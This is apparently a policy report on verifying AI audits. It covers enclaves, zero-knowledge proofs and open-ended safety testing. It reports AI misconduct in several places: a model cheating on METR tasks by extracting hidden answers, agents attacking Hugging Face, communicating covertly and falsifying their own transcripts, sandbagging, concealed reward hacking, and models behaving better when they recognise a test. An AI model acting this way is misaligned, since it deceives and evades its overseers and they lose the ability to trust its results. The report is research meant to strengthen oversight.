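Developers have tried enclaves with two government institutes. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot used an enclave with an Nvidia H100 GPU. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for a secret test. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation.

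In 2026, Google DeepMind allowed outsiders to test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. AVERI used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes that the 2024 pilot did not have to protect either side's real secrets.

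The code that ran Gemini was confidential, as were the weights. But AVERI couldn't safely approve code it hadn't read, since a hidden line might copy AVERI's prompts out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. These basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, cannot send data anywhere. Before the run, software checks that the hidden parts use only listed operations, and then both sides have to approve the code.

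Gemini's code didn't fully meet this condition. Replacing all its proprietary components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the list. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to be secure unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together to break it, but in this pilot Google was both the cloud company and the developer being tested.

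In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. That is true only if Google's uninspected code and attestation services worked as Google said. The enclave still offered better protection than a promise not to keep logs, because an employee could break such a promise by accident.

Nobody outside the pilot learned how safe Gemini was. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report, and no score was made public. Even if scores had been published, readers would have had to trust AVERI's grading, because its staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves and the attestation could show only which software produced the answers.

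The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined to work on similar methods, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

### Attacks on enclaves, and larger models

An attestation covers only what the chip measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe, in a system Meta built to run AI on private messages. In one, the system loaded some settings after the chip took the software's fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used these settings to load harmful code, and the attestation would have looked normal. If a testing enclave had the same fault, a developer could read the auditor's questions or change the answers.

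The chip's security can fail too. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that read secrets from side effects of a computation, or trick the processor about where it is storing data. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could sign false attestations. In *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, the security firm CENSUS examined the same type of Google Cloud machine that the Gemini pilot used. It confirmed that the basic protections worked, but criticised the system for relying on firmware whose source code outsiders couldn't see. Running the same test on chips from several manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also make the model easier to steal, because a thief would need to break only one of the enclaves.

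Speed is much less of a problem than it was for the 2025 prototype. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report tests of GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs. The privacy protections slowed the model by about 7% in ordinary use. The slowdown rose to about 33% with a tool that lets an auditor see the model's activations, because the tool makes the main processor send the GPU hundreds of separate instructions for each token, each over an encrypted link. These figures come from a company that sells enclave services, but they suggest that the slowdown is tolerable even for white-box testing of a model that fits on one machine.

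The Gemini pilot used a single GPU. Trask and colleagues say that the largest models will need clusters of machines with encrypted connections between them, and they have not yet shown that this works. Anthropic has noted that not all AI chips fully support enclaves, so some developers would have to test a model on different hardware than they use to serve customers.

Long agent runs are harder to isolate in an enclave than question-and-answer tests. An enclave protects secrets by restricting what leaves it, but an agent may need to search the web or attack a network. The auditor could put a simulated network inside the enclave, although that makes the software larger and harder to check. If the agent uses the real internet, the enclave can sign a record of what it received, but nobody can rerun the test under the same conditions once the websites change.

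### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can also prove its test results with a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't require readers to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, runs the test, and produces a mathematical proof that the committed model gave the reported answers to the test questions. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model's weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first complete demonstration for evaluations. It also proposed a way for users to challenge a developer to show that an answer from its live service came from the model it had tested.

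To build a proof, the developer rewrites the model's calculation as a very long list of equations. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain "sumcheck", a common way to check them. A model spends most of its time multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a large sum. To check a sum of 2^*n* terms, the checker sends *n* random challenges instead of adding up the terms. The developer must answer each challenge consistently with its earlier answers, and each round halves the remaining problem. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a false total would almost certainly lead to a contradiction. In practice, a hash can generate the challenges, so the developer can produce the proof alone and publish it.

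Checking is quick, but the developer has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, which makes proofs slow to produce. Speeds have nevertheless improved a lot. *ZKTorch* (2025) took 1,398 seconds to prove one run of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes close to what an audit needs, because it proves that a committed model reaches a claimed result on inputs the auditor chose, although its speed tests used made-up numbers instead of real text. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a system for models with about 32 billion parameters and also describes FlashProve, a rival system from Anthropic. Their reported speeds come from different hardware and security settings, so they allow only a rough comparison:

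| System | Largest model in these results | Time to produce a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| ZKTorch (2025) | 6 billion | 1,398 seconds for one run | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

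FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability of coming next. That is enough for a multiple-choice question. At 9 seconds each, proofs for 3,000 questions would take one GPU less than eight hours. Longer answers are harder to prove, because models normally select each token partly at random and FlashProve does not check this selection.

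Sable checks whole answers, including the random choices, at a cost of about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or $16 per million. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose the weights. Sable therefore suits only models whose weights are already public.

Neither system is ready for long agent runs. Sable's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens, while a 100-step agent task can easily produce 100,000. Proving time also rises faster than text length. Sable takes 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384 tokens, compared with 253 seconds for four texts a quarter as long.

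Faster methods check only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that follows a path through the network and checks the values along it. Committing to all the values took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds for its proof. However, each check reveals the weights on that path, which a developer with a secret model would want to avoid.

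Readers of a zero-knowledge proof rely on the mathematics and the software that implements it, and they need to know that the committed model is the real one. Ordinary models use rounded arithmetic that can give slightly different results on different machines, so Sable and FlashProve prove the behaviour of a version converted to whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Converted versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks, so the conversion may hardly affect an average score. In a long agent run, though, one different token early on could lead the model to act very differently. The proof would apply exactly to the model customers use only if the developer served them the converted version.

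### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid signature does not make a test useful. An auditor could submit a program that prints "no problem found" without asking the model anything, and the public would see only the program's fingerprint. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, a regulator approves the test beforehand, so readers depend on the regulator's judgement of its quality. An enclave could also sign the number of attempts and the token limit, which would help readers judge how hard the auditor tried but wouldn't show whether the elicitation was good enough.

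A developer or auditor could also leave out unfavourable runs. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best score. Enclaves could have produced valid attestations for all 27 tests. If a dangerous model passes a safety test only 10% of the time, a developer that runs the test 27 times has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.9²⁷) of at least one pass, and it can publish only the attestation for a passing run.

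To prevent this, the enclave could register each run in the public log before the run starts. Readers would then see 27 starts and one result. But a crash would look the same as a hidden failure, and whoever hosts the enclave can always switch it off. The auditor and developer would need to agree in advance how many restarts to allow, and count any missing result beyond that number as a failure.

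Scoring can matter even more than missing runs. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it hid code in its submissions to learn about the secret tests. METR calculated the result in three ways:

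| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The three figures come from the same runs, so an attestation of those runs would support all three equally well. If METR had committed to its standard rule in advance, the figure would have been 11.3 hours, because that rule counts cheating as failure. The rule still depends on METR noticing the cheating, since any it missed would count as success. It would also give a model no credit for a task it cheated on but could have solved honestly.

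Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a test if a model tampered with the surrounding software, because the software's fingerprint would change. This would work only if the system kept measuring the software throughout the run. This check probably wouldn't have caught the two tricks METR describes, since they seem to have exposed hidden information without changing the test software.

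METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Proof that METR ran its own tests would not have covered that evidence.

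## Why effort is hard to verify in open-ended safety testing

Signed records are most useful when the auditor has decided in advance what to run. If the plan is five attempts at each of 400 benchmark tasks, an outsider can count 2,000 attempts in the records and know that the work is complete. Open-ended testing has no fixed list of tests, so an outsider can't tell from a count whether it is complete.

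Red-teamers stop when they run out of time or ideas. A search for hidden aims is even vaguer, because the auditor doesn't know what the aim might be. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether four models, acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company, would try to sabotage safety research. A model that passed could still have some other aim, such as favouring one country in its policy advice. The evidence in an incident investigation is finite, but there may be far too much of it to read.

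| Type of work | When it ends | What an outsider can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Every task has had its planned attempts | The number of attempts and the scoring | Whether the tasks measure the right thing |
| Red-teaming | Time or ideas run out | The prompts, hours and tokens | Whether a better idea would have worked |
| Search for hidden aims | Time or ideas run out | The scenarios and tools | Whether anyone thought of the right aim |
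| Incident investigation | The investigators think they can explain the events | Which records they had and how they searched them | Whether they noticed and understood the records that mattered |

### Why the same hours can give different results

An auditor can't measure how well its tests cover dangers that nobody has listed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated by leaving messages in the cache of a package repository, a store of software components they were allowed to install. An auditor listing risks in June might have included secret communication between agents, but probably not this method. Once someone discovers such a route, auditors can write a test for it, but that test doesn't cover routes that are still unknown.

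Two equally long searches can also have very different chances of success. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden behaviours and sent an AI agent to find them. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent searched this model 16 times with each set of tools, always with a limit of 25,000 tokens. It found the behaviour once when it could only chat with the model. When it also had a tool that shows which concepts are active inside the model, it succeeded eight times, so even searches with the same tool and token limit had different results. With a tool that starts the model's answers for it in many different ways, it succeeded 15 times.

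More hours helped human auditors little in an experiment by AISI and its partners. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which had learned to hide some of their abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the two that were hiding abilities and wrongly judged that the other three were hiding abilities too. After another 80 hours it had classified two correctly, largely because it was now allowed to use a new method, training the models. Someone who saw only the 240 hours on a timesheet would still have been impressed. The opposing side had designed the models to mislead the team, so auditors may do better with an ordinary model.

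Skilled auditors are scarce. Business Standard reported that METR had about 35 employees and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it struggled to hire researchers because of a shortage of talent, not money.

Judgement is also hard to assess from records. One AuditBench model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool gave the auditing agent a strong clue, a feature related to the input and output formats used in competitive programming. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. A log would show that the agent received the clue, but a reviewer who didn't already know the answer might not notice it either. Paying auditors for work that can be counted in a log would also draw effort away from judgement, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts.

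### Models that recognise a test

If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, more testing may only produce more of that good behaviour. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked 12 models to tell the two apart. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

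These scores measure what a model can do when someone asks. To find out whether it thinks about being tested without a prompt, auditors usually search its written reasoning for remarks about tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's tests of two earlier Claude models:

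| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The newer model was more than three times as likely to identify a test, but an auditor who read only the reasoning would have thought that the problem had shrunk by about 80%. The question itself may have made the models suspicious, so 45.5% is not necessarily the share of tests that Opus 4.6 recognised at the time. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized".

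White-box access might reveal what a model doesn't write down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts the model's internals suggested that it suspected a test. The accuracy of such measurements is hard to check because nobody knows in which cases the model really was suspicious.

Donnelly and colleagues created such a list by training a model with 27 billion parameters to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried several methods of reading the model's activations, but none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear, even though the model mostly relied on obvious cues. The model marked 99.7% of questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, but only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. A larger model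 that had learned on its own to conceal its suspicions might be easier or harder to read, but the experiment is a reason to be cautious about the 29%.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when they added it. Other experiments, which Donnelly and colleagues cite, found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Both results can be right, because the effect may depend on the model and the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

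Even the possibility that test awareness has a large effect is a problem for auditors. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* points out that Apollo Research gave test awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. Training can also make results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at noticing the test.

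Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, regardless of how it would behave in real use. If it recognises 45% of 3,000 tests, only 1,650 are informative, and the 3/*n* bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.18%. If it recognises 99%, only 30 are informative and the bound is about 10%. The auditor's hours, tokens and signed logs would be the same in both cases. The recognised tests may also be the most important ones, since Mythos Preview's clearest suspicions of being tested came mainly in the most extreme scenarios.

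An auditor can at least measure how realistic its tests are. Li and colleagues designed EvalDetectBench so that auditors can add their own tests and measure how easily models recognise them. An audit report could give this measurement next to the number of attempts. It would not prove that the model was unaware of the tests, but readers could give less weight to the tests that were easiest to recognise.

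### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack on Hugging Face left investigators with far more evidence than they could read. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored.

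The three investigators, two of them from METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 100 hours to read a single transcript of 2 million tokens.

The team therefore used AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to decide what to read. The model went through every transcript 12 times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as an attempt to deceive humans. It picked out relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote more than 1,000 pages of analysis. The researchers read many of the messages and parts of some transcripts, usually parts the agents had selected. METR estimates that this work used about $400,000 of computing credits,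 which OpenAI provided free.

All 12 searches ran to completion, but METR discloses that for three of them the team didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis. The compute log would look the same if the researchers had read and used all of it, so it could easily give the wrong impression of their effort.

An early search for deception also missed that some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The team came across this in follow-up work and ran a new search, which found clear evidence in 96 transcripts but still missed cases the researchers knew about. Estimates also depended on the criteria used. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

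METR reports that one of its AI assistants overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make its behaviour seem more innocent than it was. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves based on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not catch the model lying in the analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

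The investigators found a good way to check whether they had enough of the evidence. On their second visit, they took 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to agents in the 285 or so transcripts it had at the time. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that these transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied many more, selected with a simple search for the name of the message board. When the team repeated its test, it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely sender of nearly all the others.

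OpenAI originally planned only a two-day visit. Without the later visits, METR would have based its conclusions on less than a third of the activity and would not have known about the falsified records. Readers can have some confidence that the final set of transcripts was close to complete, but only for the questions and dates that METR and OpenAI had agreed on. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and how training had produced their behaviour. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation of an incident's causes could take weeks or months.

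### Estimating what a search missed

Ecologists estimate how many species they haven't seen from the ones they have, and auditors can try the same with failures. One method goes back to Alan Turing, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 attempts and finds various kinds of failure, 12 of which appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt will show a new kind is

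12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

This is because exactly 12 of the 1,000 attempts each show a kind of failure that appears in none of the other 999. If the estimate is right, the next 100 attempts have about a 70% chance (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰) of showing at least one new kind, so the auditor has stopped too early.

The method assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from the same source, but a good red-teamer learns from each result. If the tester follows every discovery with five variations that cause the same failure, no kind of failure will appear only once and the estimate will fall to zero. The estimate also depends on how the auditor sorts failures into kinds, since splitting a broad category can create new kinds that appear only once. It applies only to more attempts of the same sort, so a tester with different ideas, or a user who speaks another language, might find new failures much more often.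 The 1.2% also doesn't measure how serious the next new kind of failure will be.

Another method, capture–recapture, uses the overlap between two searches. Suppose one team finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it probably found about half of all the problems there are. That suggests a total of

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

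The teams found 25 different problems between them, which leaves about five that neither found. METR used similar reasoning to check its transcripts, treating the message board as one list and the transcripts as the other.

This method works if the teams search independently and all problems are equally easy to find. In practice some are much easier to find than others, and both teams will find those. Suppose the model really has 70 problems, of which 10 are so obvious that no team would miss them and 60 are obscure. If the first team finds 10 of the obscure ones at random and the second finds five, there is about a 39% chance that they will have none of those in common. The teams would then have found 20 and 15 problems, with 10 in common, as before, and the estimate would be 30 when the truth is 70. Teams with the same training or the same AI tools are especially likely to miss the same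 problems. If the teams divide up the work, the estimate will be too high instead, because they will have few problems in common even if they have found nearly everything.

Good–Turing estimation and capture–recapture reveal little when auditors find no failures. The Good–Turing estimate is then zero, although by the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 clean attempts are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. If two teams both find nothing, the capture–recapture formula becomes zero divided by zero. Both methods are better at showing that an auditor who found some problems should keep looking.

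### Planted flaws

One way to estimate how likely an auditor is to miss a flaw is to plant flaws in a model and count how many the auditor finds. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that rewarded it and to conceal this objective when questioned. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. Three found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of similar teams runs from about 19% to 99%.

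It is hard to collect many results like this, because skilled people are busy and can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor instead, so researchers can repeat the search as often as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. They trained some on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess to it.

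The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. This standard is generous, since a real auditor who raised ten different alarms about every model would not be very useful.

| Tools the agent had | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the model's continuations of many texts that another AI had written | 58.0% |
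| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

An extra tool could make the results worse. The "honesty" adjustment often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. The way the researchers planted a flaw also made a big difference. Average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. An auditor's detection rate therefore depends as much on the planted flaws as on the auditor.

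A small number of planted flaws gives only a rough estimate of an auditor's skill. If an auditor finds eight out of ten, the 95% interval for its true detection rate is roughly 44% to 97%. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious flaw of a similar kind. After a clean result from this auditor, the reader's estimate should fall to about 8% if the auditor's true detection rate is 80%, but it could be anywhere from about 1% to 19% across the interval. If the auditor had found 80 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 87%, but somebody would have to create 100 convincing flaws and keep them secret.

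All these figures apply to natural flaws only if planted flaws resemble them. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted flaws may be easier to find, because narrow training on one behaviour leaves clear traces inside a model, while a natural flaw might be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues think theirs could be harder to find than flaws that arise by accident, because they trained the models directly to underperform and the models' written reasoning gave no clues. Nobody has a large collection of natural hidden aims to settle the question. A high score on planted flaws is therefore weak evidence that an auditor would find natural ones. A low score is more informative, because readers have good reason to doubt an auditor's clean results if it misses most of a set of fairly obvious planted flaws.

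Tests with planted flaws also need harmless models, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by calling every model dangerous. Taylor and colleagues included harmless models with odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, and these exposed their team's false alarms.

### What automated auditing tools can record

Automated tools can make an open-ended search easier to inspect. Petri, an open-source tool published on Anthropic's alignment blog, starts from "seed instructions", short descriptions of situations to explore. An AI model turns each seed into a long conversation with the model under test, and Petri scores the transcript for worrying or bizarre behaviour. An auditor can save every seed, message and score, along with the model versions and the number of attempts. Someone else could then rerun the search or score the same transcripts with a different model, whereas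 a week of work by a human red-teamer would be much harder to repeat.

The seeds still depend on someone's judgement. Sheshadri and colleagues used 106 default seeds, which they describe as focusing on a fairly narrow set of scenarios, largely opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. In 64 investigations of models that gave in to users who were wrong, the agent succeeded 41 times with Petri's transcripts, compared with 17 without them. But with models that withheld information to protect animals, the transcripts reduced its successes from 60 to 37. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it otherwise did. The log of such an audit would contain 106 extra conversations and look more thorough, even though the agent did less searching of its own.

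Recorded evidence doesn't help if the auditor misinterprets it. One AuditBench model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues also kept only the 50 highest-scoring transcripts for each model, so signs of a subtle flaw could have been in one of the other 56. If an auditor keeps the low-scoring transcripts too, a reviewer can check a sample of them.

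Reviewers should be careful about using a similar AI model for this check. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic's assessment because many of the models that evaluated Opus 4.8 came from the same family. If they agreed that a transcript was harmless, they might have been making the same mistake. A model from another developer, or a person, would give a more independent opinion.

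### Whether it is too early to talk about verification

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argues that most talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because an auditor can only verify a claim that is precise enough to be true or false. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that what AI companies publish about the risk of losing control of AI is too general to verify, and that no company addresses all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A company can report good scores on alignment benchmarks even if its training only taught the model to do well on those benchmarks.

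Cotra thinks outside investigators should therefore spend more time producing evidence. They would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, finding creative ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but could form their own view of the difficult judgements. They could also see which investigators were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra admits that the Hugging Face report only partly meets this standard, since it includes the team's methods but not its prompts or code.

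Cotra's argument is strongest for the risk she is writing about. Claims about other risks can be much more precise. For example, an auditor can check today whether the claim "No model completed this simulated attack within 10 million tokens" is true. Cotra also considers verification a valuable role for outside groups, so the disagreement is mostly about priorities.

Partial evidence can also be useful before the risk is fully understood. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who is cautious about generalizing beyond the test settings, said there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. That conclusion is limited, but it counts against one of the more frightening explanations for the cheating that auditors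 have seen.

An auditor's own work can be checked before claims about risk improve. METR could measure what share of the agents' activity its transcripts contained without first agreeing with OpenAI on how dangerous the agents were. Cotra's approach needs checks like this because investigators choose which evidence to publish. A reader could have studied every quotation in the first draft closely and still not known that the transcripts were missing about 70% of the activity.

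## What audit reports disclose and withhold

An auditor may keep good records of its hours, token budgets and untested cells, but most readers see only the published report. To judge the search, they need to know what the auditor set out to examine, on which dates, and with what staff, access and computing budget. They also need to know where the search fell short, including tests the auditor planned but dropped, and attempts that crashed or produced no useful result. Because the developer may have influenced the text, the report should disclose any payment, any redactions (material the auditor removed at the developer's request) and any right the developer had to review the report or block its publication.

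Three voluntary documents each cover part of this list. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, mainly sets out what to report about the tests themselves, such as the model version, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores. It is meant mainly for the reports that developers publish with their models, so it is less useful for an outside auditor's contract. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, focuses more on the auditor's independence and access. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is most useful on scope, because it separates re-running a developer's tests from adding new ones, and "independently assessed" could mean either.

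### True statements that mislead

An audit report can mislead without stating anything false, most simply by leaving out an unfavourable result. Readers can notice the omission only if they know how many tests the auditor planned.

A developer can also quote an auditor accurately but omit the important part. Anthropic publishes "risk reports" that assess the dangers of its own models. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February report about models that might automate research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but it did not think the report's evidence was good enough to show this, and it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. The statement "METR agreed that the risk was very low" would be true, but it would omit METR's criticism of the evidence.

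METR agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. This evidence included METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. Anthropic could not have relied on the lack of such reports when it decided to release the model.

METR also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that a reader with only the summary could not have caught. A single answer can matter in a survey this small, and METR objected to the sample size as well.

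A statement that a developer redacted nothing can mislead, because the developer may have left sensitive material out of the document from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions in the February report. But the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a survey and internal tests, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

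A vague description of scope can make a brief review sound thorough. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) avoids this by stating at the top that the reviewers read only Anthropic's internal risk report and that their review is relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. A reader told only that METR had reviewed the document and that Anthropic had redacted nothing would have far too much confidence in the review.

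The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

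An audit's conclusion can also be sound but published too late to affect a decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The review is still useful as a check on Anthropic's judgement in July, but it came too late for people to act on the warning while the July models were new.

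### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a much larger study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which could make dangerous abilities appear sooner than anyone had prepared for. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

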